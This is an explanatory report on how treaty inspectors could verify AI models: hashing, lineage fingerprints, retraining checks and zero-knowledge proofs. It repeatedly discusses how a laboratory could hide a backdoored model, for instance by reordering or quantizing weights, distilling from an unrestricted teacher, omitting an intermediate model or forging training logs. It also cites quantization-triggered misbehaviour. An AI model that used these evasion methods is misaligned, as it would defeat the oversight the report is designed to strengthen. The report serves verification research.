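Hashing a file on a disk doesn't show an inspector which model the laboratory's servers are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how secure chips could show this. The chips would hash the weights during training, testing and use, confirm that they were the same each time, and report the result in an attestation, a signed statement of which software and weights the hardware is running. In 2025 this was estimated to need another one to four years of work, and it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure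 enough.

### Why a mismatch proves little

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for North Korea, which did not want to give the United States a list of targets before negotiations had made progress. They covered a map of the country with a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart, and gave each point a leaf in a Merkle tree, even where there was nothing to declare. If American intelligence suspected a site, the United States would name its coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there.

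An inspectorate would like to do the same with models. It could search a disk, hash whatever it found and ask the laboratory to prove whether each hash was in its declaration. The hash would then have to identify a model the way fixed coordinates identify a weapons depot, but anyone who has a model can change its hash in a moment.

Most such changes are innocent. The weights of H-0031 take up 112 billion bits, and flipping the least significant bit of one weight would change the hash completely but make no noticeable difference to the model's answers. Saving the same weights in another file format or in a different order within the file also changes the hash.

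Engineers often reduce the precision of a model's weights, a process called quantization, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At four bits per weight instead of 16, H-0031 would shrink from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Its answers would usually be a little worse but recognisably the same. However, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers built models that seemed benign at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. An inspector therefore could not approve a quantized copy just because the original was harmless.

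Merging an adapter has a similar effect. While the adapter is a separate file, an inspector can match its hash and the base model's hash to the declaration. Once someone adds BA to W and saves the result, the merged model is one large file that matches neither hash. The inspector could repeat the addition, but would need the same software and rounding to get identical bytes.

The most awkward change to deal with is reordering a model's internal units. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers to the next, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4, the sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Swapping the order of both gives 5 × 4 + 3 × 2, which is still 26. A whole model's output also stays the same if every layer follows the new order, but its hash changes. The number of ways to order a list of 4,096 numbers has about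 13,000 digits, so an inspectorate could not list all the resulting hashes in advance.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, randomly reordered the internal units of OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and gave the original and reordered models the same ten random tokens. For each token, a language model scores every possible next token. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.0000821, even though the changes in one of the sets of weights that Zhang and colleagues compared added up to about 2.7 million. Ten tokens would be too few to test most claims about a model's behaviour, but here the mathematics already guarantees identical outputs apart from rounding.

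Somebody who wanted to disguise a model could make changes like these on purpose, and the hash would not reveal the disguise. This matters less for the users model signing was designed for, such as NVIDIA's customers, who want the check to succeed and can download the model again if it fails. An inspector would need to use a mismatch as evidence for an accusation. But a laboratory's disks may hold hundreds of ordinary models that nobody has to declare, so an unlisted hash could belong to one of them, to a converted copy of a declared model, or to a prohibited system.

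### Three remedies and their costs

A treaty could prescribe the form in which laboratories hash their weights. Sharif's proposal, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in October 2026, would arrange the blocks of weights in a fixed order before hashing them. For large models, it would hash each layer separately and combine the results in a Merkle tree. An inspector could convert any file to the prescribed form before hashing it, so a change of format alone would no longer cause a mismatch. Hashing by layer would also help with some merged adapters, because any layer the adapter did not change would still match the base model.

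A prescribed form requires a specification that somebody has to extend for every new model design, and conversion software that both sides trust. The existing signing tool does not do this conversion, since version 1.1.1 can hash only files and pieces of files. A prescribed form would not help with quantized copies. It could in principle undo reordering by sorting the internal units according to some rule, but if someone also changed a single weight slightly, the hash would still be different.

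A second remedy is to make laboratories declare each changed version. The Coalition for Secure AI already tells producers to re-sign a model after fine-tuning or quantizing it. In Sharif's draft, the record for a quantized copy contains the hashes of the original and the copy, the identity of the conversion program and the largest error in each layer. An inspector could run the same program on the original and check whether it produces the same file. The entries could be linked as in Perry and Zhukov's warhead records, where each entry includes the root of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking every later link.

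This would take researchers time, though less than it might seem. If Laboratory L merged all 600 of its adapter checkpoints into the base model, it would have to declare another 600 hashes. A computer could calculate them in about ten hours, and software could file them as one batch. The bigger problem is that honest laboratories would sometimes forget to record a conversion, which would look just like concealing a model. Still, if conversions normally came with a record, an inspector would have better reason to ask about a file that had none.

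The third remedy is to store a similarity fingerprint beside the hash. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays nearly the same when the weights change a little. Researchers developed it mainly as evidence that one model descends from another. Zhang and colleagues propose one with 16 rows of 256 numbers, about 16 kilobytes, and count two models as related if the distance between their fingerprints is below 24. Reordering OPT-1.3B moved its fingerprint by only 0.0049, and the 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, were each 0.0041 from the original. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another fingerprint that takes up less than 0.3 megabytes and also survives reordering and reduced precision.

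Both methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, which a laboratory may not want to give. They also replace an exact test with a judgement about how similar two models must be to count as related, and some methods are unreliable. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, note that simply reordering the weights defeats direct comparison. Tang and colleagues found that an older method, which compares models' internal activity, gave unrelated models scores that only related models should get.

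A fingerprint that is insensitive to small changes will also miss some dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version with its refusals removed, and both were 0.6330 from the base model. This is probably because their fingerprint uses only the weights that direct the model's attention, while the usual way of removing refusals edits other weights. H-0031's fingerprint would probably be close to those of Alder-7B and all its harmless variants, so a search by fingerprint alone would flag them all.

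The hash therefore has to remain the main identifier, with the fingerprint as a second check on files whose hashes do not match. If an unlisted file at University U had nearly the same fingerprint as H-0031, the inspector could ask the university where the file came from and whether it was a converted copy. The university might have a good answer, such as that the file is an ordinary copy of Alder-7B.

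## Lineage: testing which model an artifact came from

If University U says its file is an ordinary copy of Alder-7B, the inspector can compare the file's hash with the one Alder-7B's developer published. A converted copy will not match, so the inspector has to work out from the file itself which model it came from. A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its weights derive. Researchers have developed lineage tests mainly to catch companies that pass off somebody else's model as their own, but an inspectorate could use them to check the base-model field of a declaration.

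### Why the base model matters

An inspector will judge H-0031's abilities largely by its declared base model. A dishonest laboratory could therefore make a dangerous model look weak by fine-tuning a stronger model of the same size and writing "Alder-7B" on the form.

The base model also has a developer, who can supply reference weights and may know about the model's faults, many of which its descendants inherit. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models. It also cites a method of detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights. An inspector who suspected that H-0031 contained a second, undeclared backdoor would want to start from its true base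 model.

A declaration can name the correct base model and still omit an intermediate model. Suppose Laboratory L first trained Alder-7B on weapons questions, which produced an undeclared Model X, and then planted the backdoor in Model X. The entry for H-0031 would correctly list Alder-7B as an ancestor but leave out the more dangerous Model X.

Public records would not help much with this. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's base model in an optional field, but nobody verifies what they enter. They cite an earlier survey that found more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent. Most of those omissions are probably innocent, which makes a deliberate one harder to spot.

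### Comparing the weights

Researchers call a test white-box if it requires access to a model's weights. The simplest white-box test treats the weights of two models as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, so a model and its descendant usually score close to 1. Two models that started from different random weights score close to 0, even if they have the same design. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the open model Mistral-7B with a copy compressed to about four bits per weight and got 0.998. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

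Cosine similarity fails if somebody has reordered the model's internal units, so researchers have looked for measurements that do not depend on the order. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer. Plotting these figures from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. They rescale the curves and calculate how closely those of two models correlate. Other tests use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in each of its main directions and are also unaffected by reordering.

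Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get round reordering with some algebra. Each block of a language model adds a correction to the numbers that pass through it. One matrix, W_in, spreads the numbers over a large set of internal units, and another, W_out, brings them back to their original width, d. The test multiplies the two:

M = W_out W_in

If somebody reorders the internal units, the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out move together, and the product stays the same. But M alone would not prove ancestry, because training gives M a similar component along its diagonal in every model. Thakur and Khoury subtract that shared component:

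R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They call R, scaled to a standard length, a centered residual signature. To compare two models, they calculate the cosine similarity between the models' R matrices for each block and average the results.

They tested it on 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs of small models, each with about 30 million parameters. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a model that had lost 70% of its weights. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004. They also tested it on Meta's Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Two fine-tuned descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. A third, Code Llama, had much more training and scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less.

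That wide gap is weaker formal evidence than it looks. If the suspect model were also unrelated, it would have a one in eight chance of scoring higher than all seven others. In general, outscoring n independent models gives a p-value no lower than 1/(n + 1), and few model designs have even seven independent copies.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that estimates the probability that one model derives from another. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the weights, always from the same positions, instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and a scan takes about two minutes. From these samples it calculates the cosine similarity, the spread curves and the singular values, and it compares some smaller parts of the model. A formula turns the results into the probability. At 0.90 or more the tool reports a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 the result is inconclusive.

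Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 suspect models and 8 candidate base models. They set two suspects aside as known hard cases. The tool found no match for one, which had extra layers added, and could only partly read the format of the other, a compressed copy. It matched the remaining 13 to the right base model, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, though one scored 0.66. These are good results, but the sample is small. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could be almost 3% and the detection rate as low as 79%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

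One of the 13 had changed so little in fine-tuning that the tool classed it as a converted copy of its base model. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the rounding errors in a heavily compressed copy can be as large as the changes from light fine-tuning. H-0031 was also lightly fine-tuned, so if University U's file were compressed, modelDNA could confirm that it came from Alder-7B without showing whether it was Alder-7B itself or the version with the backdoor. A better method would be to subtract Alder-7B's weights from both the file and the declared H-0031, and compare what is left.

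### Comparing the behaviour

If a holder refuses to show the weights, or offers the model only as an online service, inspectors can use black-box tests, which need only the model's answers.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that a model inherits. Their method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those where the base model chooses the same wrong option by a clear margin, whatever order the options come in, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that option. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The examiner puts them to the suspect model and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. When the base model was Qwen-2.5-7B, its official chat version agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model from the same company agreed on 10.

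The evaluation of Stemma used 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, with 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to misclassify 1% of the unrelated pairs as related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. That 1% is only six or seven pairs, so a few difficult cases determined the threshold.

Results like these also depend heavily on how the examiner prompts the models. An earlier method, Model Provenance Testing, compares the next words that two models predict. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found 146 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. On the Stemma pairs, at the 1% threshold, it found only 19.4%, partly because many of the base models received plain text while their descendants received prompts in a chat format. When all the models received plain text, the best of the older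 methods found 81.6%. An inspector who used the wrong prompt format could miss most of the relations without knowing it.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on memory instead. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing still shows faintly under later writing. Language models similarly remember recent training data a little better than older data, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. The test works as follows:

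1. The base model's owner takes a sample of training passages and notes the order in which the model saw them.
2. The examiner measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage.
3. The examiner calculates whether the later passages are more probable than the earlier ones.

Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. Any correlation between an independent model and that order is therefore due to chance, and the examiner can calculate exactly how likely a correlation of a given strength would be. This gives the test a firmer basis than the other methods, whose thresholds depend on which unrelated models were tested.

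The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a test on enough passages can detect them reliably. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models that had lost much of their quality in fine-tuning.

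The test also found an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The documentation says the developers removed duplicate passages from the training data, but the model's memory fits the order of the original data, duplicates included, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A wrong entry in a declaration could also be an honest mistake.

### False alarms in a large search

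An inspector who tests one suspicious file can live with a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a search through many files the same rate is much worse. Suppose an inspectorate uses Stemma to compare 1,000 pairs of models, of which 10 are truly related:

- true relations found: 0.878 × 10 ≈ 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 990 ≈ 10

More than half of the 19 flagged pairs would be false positives. The search would still be useful, because the inspectorate could ask to compare the weights of those 19 pairs, which is far easier than comparing all 1,000. But it could not accuse anyone based on the first test alone. Zhang, Safronov and Martin themselves advise against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

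The same problem arises when an inspector compares one suspect model with a long list of possible base models. If each comparison has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, testing 50 unrelated candidates produces at least one false match about 39% of the time.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, deal with this by judging all the candidates together. They send up to 100,000 prompts to the suspect and every candidate, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out. With enough prompts, and under some statistical assumptions, the list contains every true ancestor in the pool with a probability the examiner chooses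 beforehand, such as 95%.

The benchmark had 455 models of up to three billion parameters. When the pool held 50 candidates and two were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average. The method can therefore handle a model with several ancestors, a case most tests ignore. However, the guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so the list can still include candidates that are not ancestors. The method also cannot find a base model outside the pool, such as one that a laboratory has never released.

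### The Pangu dispute

A 2025 dispute between two Chinese companies shows what can happen when a lineage test is published before anyone has agreed on what counts as a match. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had built its model by expanding and further training Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

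The main evidence was the correlation between the two models' spread curves, which averaged 0.927 over the four types of matrix. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves survived when Alibaba openly expanded one of its own models in this way.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that critics had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in the code Huawei released. Huawei acknowledged in its statement that the team had drawn on other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That would explain the notice, since a company can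 reuse code without reusing weights. Then an anonymous person claiming to work at Huawei alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with its rivals (Inside Telecom, *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*). HonestAGI's analysis meanwhile disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

A score of 0.927 is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is little data for judging how high unrelated models can score. Different models within Alibaba's Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which compares several fingerprints, found that one it calls PDF gave high scores even to models with independent origins. PDF is probably the same method, since Yoon and colleagues call theirs "parameter distribution fingerprinting". These weaknesses don't show that Huawei's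 model is independent, but a high score on this test alone is not enough to establish that one model came from another.

Both models' weights were public, so the two companies could have asked a third party to run several tests and publish the results, but there was no examiner both accepted and no agreed threshold. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days over the score alone until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models. Their tool prints those background scores beside every result, and the strongest conclusion it reports is that one model's weights are statistically consistent with derivation from another's.

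An inspectorate would face the same argument, but between two governments. It would do better to choose the tests, thresholds and set of unrelated models before any accusation arises, because afterwards each side will favour whichever test suits it.

### Which model came first

Most of these tests are symmetric, meaning that they give the same result if the two models are swapped. An inspector who finds two related models in a laboratory's private files therefore cannot use a symmetric test to determine which one the laboratory made from the other. This is not a problem when the base model is public, since its release date shows that it came first.

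Li and colleagues solve this with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose Alder-7B has two descendants, H-0031 and a harmless chatbot. Each training run moved the weights in its own direction, and with billions of weights, two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The directions from Alder-7B to its two descendants therefore form roughly a right angle, with a cosine near 0. The directions from H-0031 to Alder-7B and to the chatbot form a smaller angle, because both reverse the change made by H-0031's training. If both descendants moved equally far, this angle is 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.71. Li and colleagues take the model with the lower cosine to be the parent.

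Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models from 16 families. It identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases with one witness, and in 99.4% when they averaged over all the available witnesses. An older method, which takes the model with the smaller weights as the parent, was correct in 76.9%. The benchmark's correct answers came from what developers had written on Hugging Face, so it relies on the same self-reporting that such tests are meant to check.

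The method is less reliable for a model that has barely changed. If H-0031 had moved only a hundredth as far as the chatbot, the cosine measured from H-0031 would be about 0.01 instead of 0.71, and a little noise could reverse the result. Another lightly trained descendant of Alder-7B would be a better comparison model than the chatbot. An earlier checkpoint of H-0031 would be a poor one, because its changes point in the same direction as H-0031's.

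Ogawa and colleagues try to reconstruct a whole family tree of models without seeing any weights. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a task, the model gives higher probabilities to examples of that task, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. The method compares these probabilities across tasks to estimate which model is whose parent. In 25 small trees that Ogawa and colleagues built themselves, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, and 56% of the time with similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would be right about one time in six.

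Neither method would find Model X, the undeclared model between Alder-7B and H-0031, unless the inspector already had a copy. Ogawa and colleagues explicitly assume that no intermediate model is missing, and the other tests would correctly report that H-0031 descends from Alder-7B.

However, an inspector could use the geometry behind the witness method to look for traces of Model X. Suppose the laboratory declares H-0031 and another model, H-0032, as separate fine-tunes of Alder-7B. If that is true, their changes from Alder-7B should be nearly perpendicular. If the laboratory had built both on Model X, they would share the changes that produced Model X. If those changes were about as large as the later ones, the cosine between the two models' total changes from Alder-7B would be close to 0.5. The laboratory might have an innocent explanation, such as using much of the same training data for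 both, but the inspector would know to ask for one.

### Merging and distillation

A merged model combines the weights of several others, so it has more than one parent. Merging is popular among hobbyists because it requires no training. In the simplest case, each weight y of the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

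Because modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, it can search for the mix of parent models that best reproduces a merged model's samples. Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, whose maker had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models. They recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, even though the maker had used a more complicated method than plain averaging. The tool still rated the evidence for a merge as ambiguous, partly because two of the parent models were so similar.

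The calculation needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent and listed its grandparents instead, the result described the model's distant ancestry rather than which models were merged and in what shares. A declaration should therefore name every parent of a merged model and each parent's share, because an inspector can check a stated recipe much more easily than discover one.

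Distillation is a more serious problem for an inspector. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour, but nobody copies any weights. In experiments by Thakur and Khoury, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002 against their teachers, while independent models scored 0.003. The students had learned something, since they agreed with their teachers more often after distillation than before. But no test that compares weights can detect distillation, because the student's weights bear no relation to the teacher's.

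Laboratory L could train Alder-7B on many answers from a much stronger "teacher" model that refuses nothing. A white-box test would correctly identify Alder-7B as the base model, but the inspector would wrongly conclude that the new model was about as capable as Alder-7B. A black-box test might detect the teacher's influence, but the inspector could mistake it for copied weights. The declaration therefore needs a line for teacher models beside the one for the base model. To verify that line, an inspector would have to look for the teacher's answers in the training data.

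A determined holder can also deliberately weaken fingerprints, and published attacks have defeated some that researchers believed to be robust. Few of the detection rates above allow for this. Zhang, Safronov and Martin assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, and Li and colleagues exclude tampering from their claims. Thakur and Khoury did test disguised models, but mostly small ones. The absence of a match therefore proves little if a laboratory has a motive to hide a model's origin. A strong match on several different tests is much better evidence, because it is unlikely to occur by chance.

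### What the base model's owner has to share

Every lineage test needs something from the base model as well as from the suspect, and the amount varies a good deal.

| Test | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Samples of the weights | A fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes |
| Centered residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights | Weights, and independent models of the same shape to set the threshold |
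| Witness Overlap (Li and colleagues) | Weights | Weights, and those of a third model in the family |
| Stemma (Zhang, Safronov and Martin) | Answers to 40 questions, each in four orders | The score it gives to each possible answer |
| Provenance sets (Qiu and colleagues) | Answers to up to 100,000 prompts | Answers to the same prompts |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The probability it gives to each training passage | Some of its training passages, in order |

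If the base model is open, an inspector can download nearly everything in the last column except the order of the training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner could disclose only a harmless part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in the training data, and let a third party run the test on that part.

A closed base model is harder to test against because its owner will usually treat the weights as a trade secret. The owner may also be in a country outside the treaty, with no duty to answer the inspectorate. Even an owner who cooperates may have an interest in the result. A company that suspects a rival of theft would want a match, while one that secretly supplied the laboratory would not, and either could hand over data from the wrong model.

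As a precaution, developers could deposit a fingerprint and the hash of the weights with the inspectorate when they finish a model, before anyone has a reason to want a particular result. Fingerprints would need little storage, since modelDNA's reference library of 37 base models takes up 57 megabytes. The inspectorate would still have to check that each fingerprint came from the model named on it, so someone it trusts would have to run the software on the owner's weights at least once.

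## Training data and training method: checking how an artifact was made

An inspector who has confirmed that H-0031 descends from Alder-7B still doesn't know what Laboratory L trained it to do. The laboratory may have planted the backdoor it declared, a different one, or both. To find out, the inspector needs the training data and the method, meaning the code and settings that turned the data into new weights. With a model this small, the inspector can check both by repeating the training.

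### What to declare about the data

The data may be as dangerous as the model, and they are much easier to steal. H-0031's training data are only about 40 megabytes of text. Anyone who stole that text could download Alder-7B and make a close copy of H-0031 in about 20 minutes on one chip. They could also use the text to train a stronger base model released years later, so the retention date should cover the data as well as the weights.

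Dangerous training data may not look alarming. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 financial questions with subtly risky answers, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile investments. Researchers used 3,000 of them to make a model that also misbehaves outside finance.

The laboratory could expand H-0031's short data entry to read:

- Source: 16,000 exercises from a public collection, and 4,000 that a named commercial model wrote for the laboratory.
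- Size: 20,000 exercises, 10 million tokens, used once each.
- Hazardous content: 4,000 exercises with deliberate security flaws; nothing about weapons.
- Commitment: the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf for each exercise, in training order.
- Method: version of the code, settings, random seed, type of chip.

The source line would reveal a teacher model, which no comparison of weights can detect. The commitment lets an inspector ask for particular exercises without taking the whole set. If hidden weapons documents made up 1% of the exercises, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If they made up 0.1%, a sample that size would include one only 26% of the time, so it would be better for inspectors to scan all of a small dataset on the laboratory's premises.

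Software could fill in much of this. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that hashes the dataset, the model and the settings during training and signs the resulting record. So far it works only with tables and images, not with text.

### Training the model again

A commitment fixes what the laboratory says it trained on, but it doesn't show that the laboratory really did so. The inspectorate can check by repeating the training:

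1. Before training, the laboratory commits to the base model, the data, the code and the random seed, a number that determines every choice the program makes at random.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and commits to them as well.
3. The inspectorate runs the same code on the same data, either from the beginning or from one checkpoint to the next.
4. It compares its weights with the ones the laboratory committed to.

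Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. Other researchers then found ways to forge a training log that would pass the check, using less computation than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues recount in *SciCheck* (2026).

In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which, like one of the lineage tests, relies on models memorizing recent text better than older text. A verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the log places just before it. The test is fast, but Liu and Sharma found in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that it often misses data added to the declared set, because the model memorizes the declared text either way. This is a serious weakness for a treaty, since a laboratory could train on all 20,000 declared exercises and add a few hundred undeclared ones.

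Nguyen and colleagues went back to repeating the training, but only for randomly chosen segments. The draw takes place after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, so a forger cannot know which segments to get right. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching the forgery is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

When half the run is fake, five checks catch it 97% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on very small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They also tried to spot forged runs from training statistics alone, but this failed whenever the forger had copied a genuine run's statistics.

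Random checks work less well when the cheating is concentrated in a few training steps. Suppose H-0031's training took 200 steps of 100 exercises each, and the laboratory used undeclared data in five of those steps. Checking five steps at random would miss all the undeclared data about 88% of the time. Random checks are more likely to catch a contractor who skips training to save money, because the contractor has to fake many steps, than a laboratory that wants to teach a model one extra thing and has to fake only a few.

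For H-0031, the inspectorate can avoid this problem by repeating the whole run. On an H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, somewhat slower than in the earlier 14-minute estimate, this takes

4.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,050 seconds

or about 18 minutes. If the 60 runs in the laboratory's wider study were the same size, the chip could repeat them all in under 18 hours. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep it busy for about 8,000 years.

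A full repeat of the training would also expose an undeclared intermediate such as Model X, which the lineage tests miss. If the repeat started from the published Alder-7B, its final weights would differ from the declared model's.

None of this works without the base model. If it is closed, the inspectorate would have to repeat the training on a machine that both it and the owner trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built. Each repeat also produces a new copy of a hazardous model, which the inspectorate then has to guard or delete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and only three include rerunning declared work. That may be because the proposals focus on large training runs, which cost far more to repeat.

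### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculation can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, and numbers near it are 32 apart. A chip that calculates 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 from left to right gets 1. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the result rounds back to −65,504 and the total is 0.

Different chips add numbers in different ways. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. Such differences accumulate over a training run, so the inspectorate's weights may have a different hash from the laboratory's even if nobody cheated.

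Laboratories could largely avoid this by using software that fixes the order of every operation, and the inspectorate could repeat the run on the same type of chip. Fixing the order often slows training considerably, which is a serious problem for a frontier developer but hardly matters to a laboratory whose run takes an hour instead of 18 minutes. It also lets the inspector check for an exact match by comparing hashes, so a treaty could reasonably require such software for small hazardous models.

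An inspectorate without access to the right chip could emulate it in software. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round, and wrote a program that reproduces their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The results matched bit for bit in every test. But training also involves other operations, and an ordinary processor is so much slower that an inspector would use it for single steps rather than whole runs.

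If exact repetition isn't possible, the inspectorate has to decide how large a difference to accept. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest results vary across ten types of chip. They compared gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight, because gradients show small deviations more clearly than weights do. They tested the method on four models, including Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open model with four billion parameters. It caught every attack they tried, such as skipped data and tampered inputs. In their tests, an attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The same attack got past each of three older methods, including proof-of-learning, in at least one setting.

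Honest training steps exceeded the measured range at most 0.433% of the time. At that rate, an honest laboratory would more likely than not fail at least one of 200 separate checks, if the errors were independent. Su and colleagues triple the tolerance for actual use, which makes false alarms much rarer. Their method still has limits that matter for a treaty, because it targets only deviations that show up in the gradients and does not keep the data private when the verifiers open part of the run.

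Liu and Sharma's system has the trainer's own computer record a hash of the training data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. An inspector can then confirm whether or not the training included a particular text. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the amount was large enough to poison a model meaningfully. In tests on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, it slowed training of the largest by at most 19%.

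The drawback is that part of the system runs on the trainer's machine, inside a program scrambled to stop the trainer from altering or imitating it. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this protection is an engineering assumption. It may be good enough for the public ranking of research results they built the system for, but a government with a capable intelligence service could put far more effort into breaking the program.

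### Proofs that keep the data secret

A laboratory may refuse to let inspectors repeat its training if the data concern weapons or the base model is a trade secret. It could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince inspectors that the declared procedure, applied to the committed base model and data, produces the committed weights, without revealing anything else. An honest laboratory can always prove this, and a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "zero-knowledge proof" for any short proof, but a short proof doesn't necessarily hide anything.

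To make such a proof, software rewrites the training as a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each number in the resulting matrix is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number, and the prover must give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A prover who started with a false sum will almost certainly fail. In practice the prover can derive the random numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages.

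*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Three more recent systems deal with language models:

- Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove single steps in the training of an adapter.
- Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine the proofs for all steps into one certificate. It shows that a model came from a public base model by the declared procedure and from the committed data.
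- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, don't prove the training at all. They prove how well the finished model does on a test.

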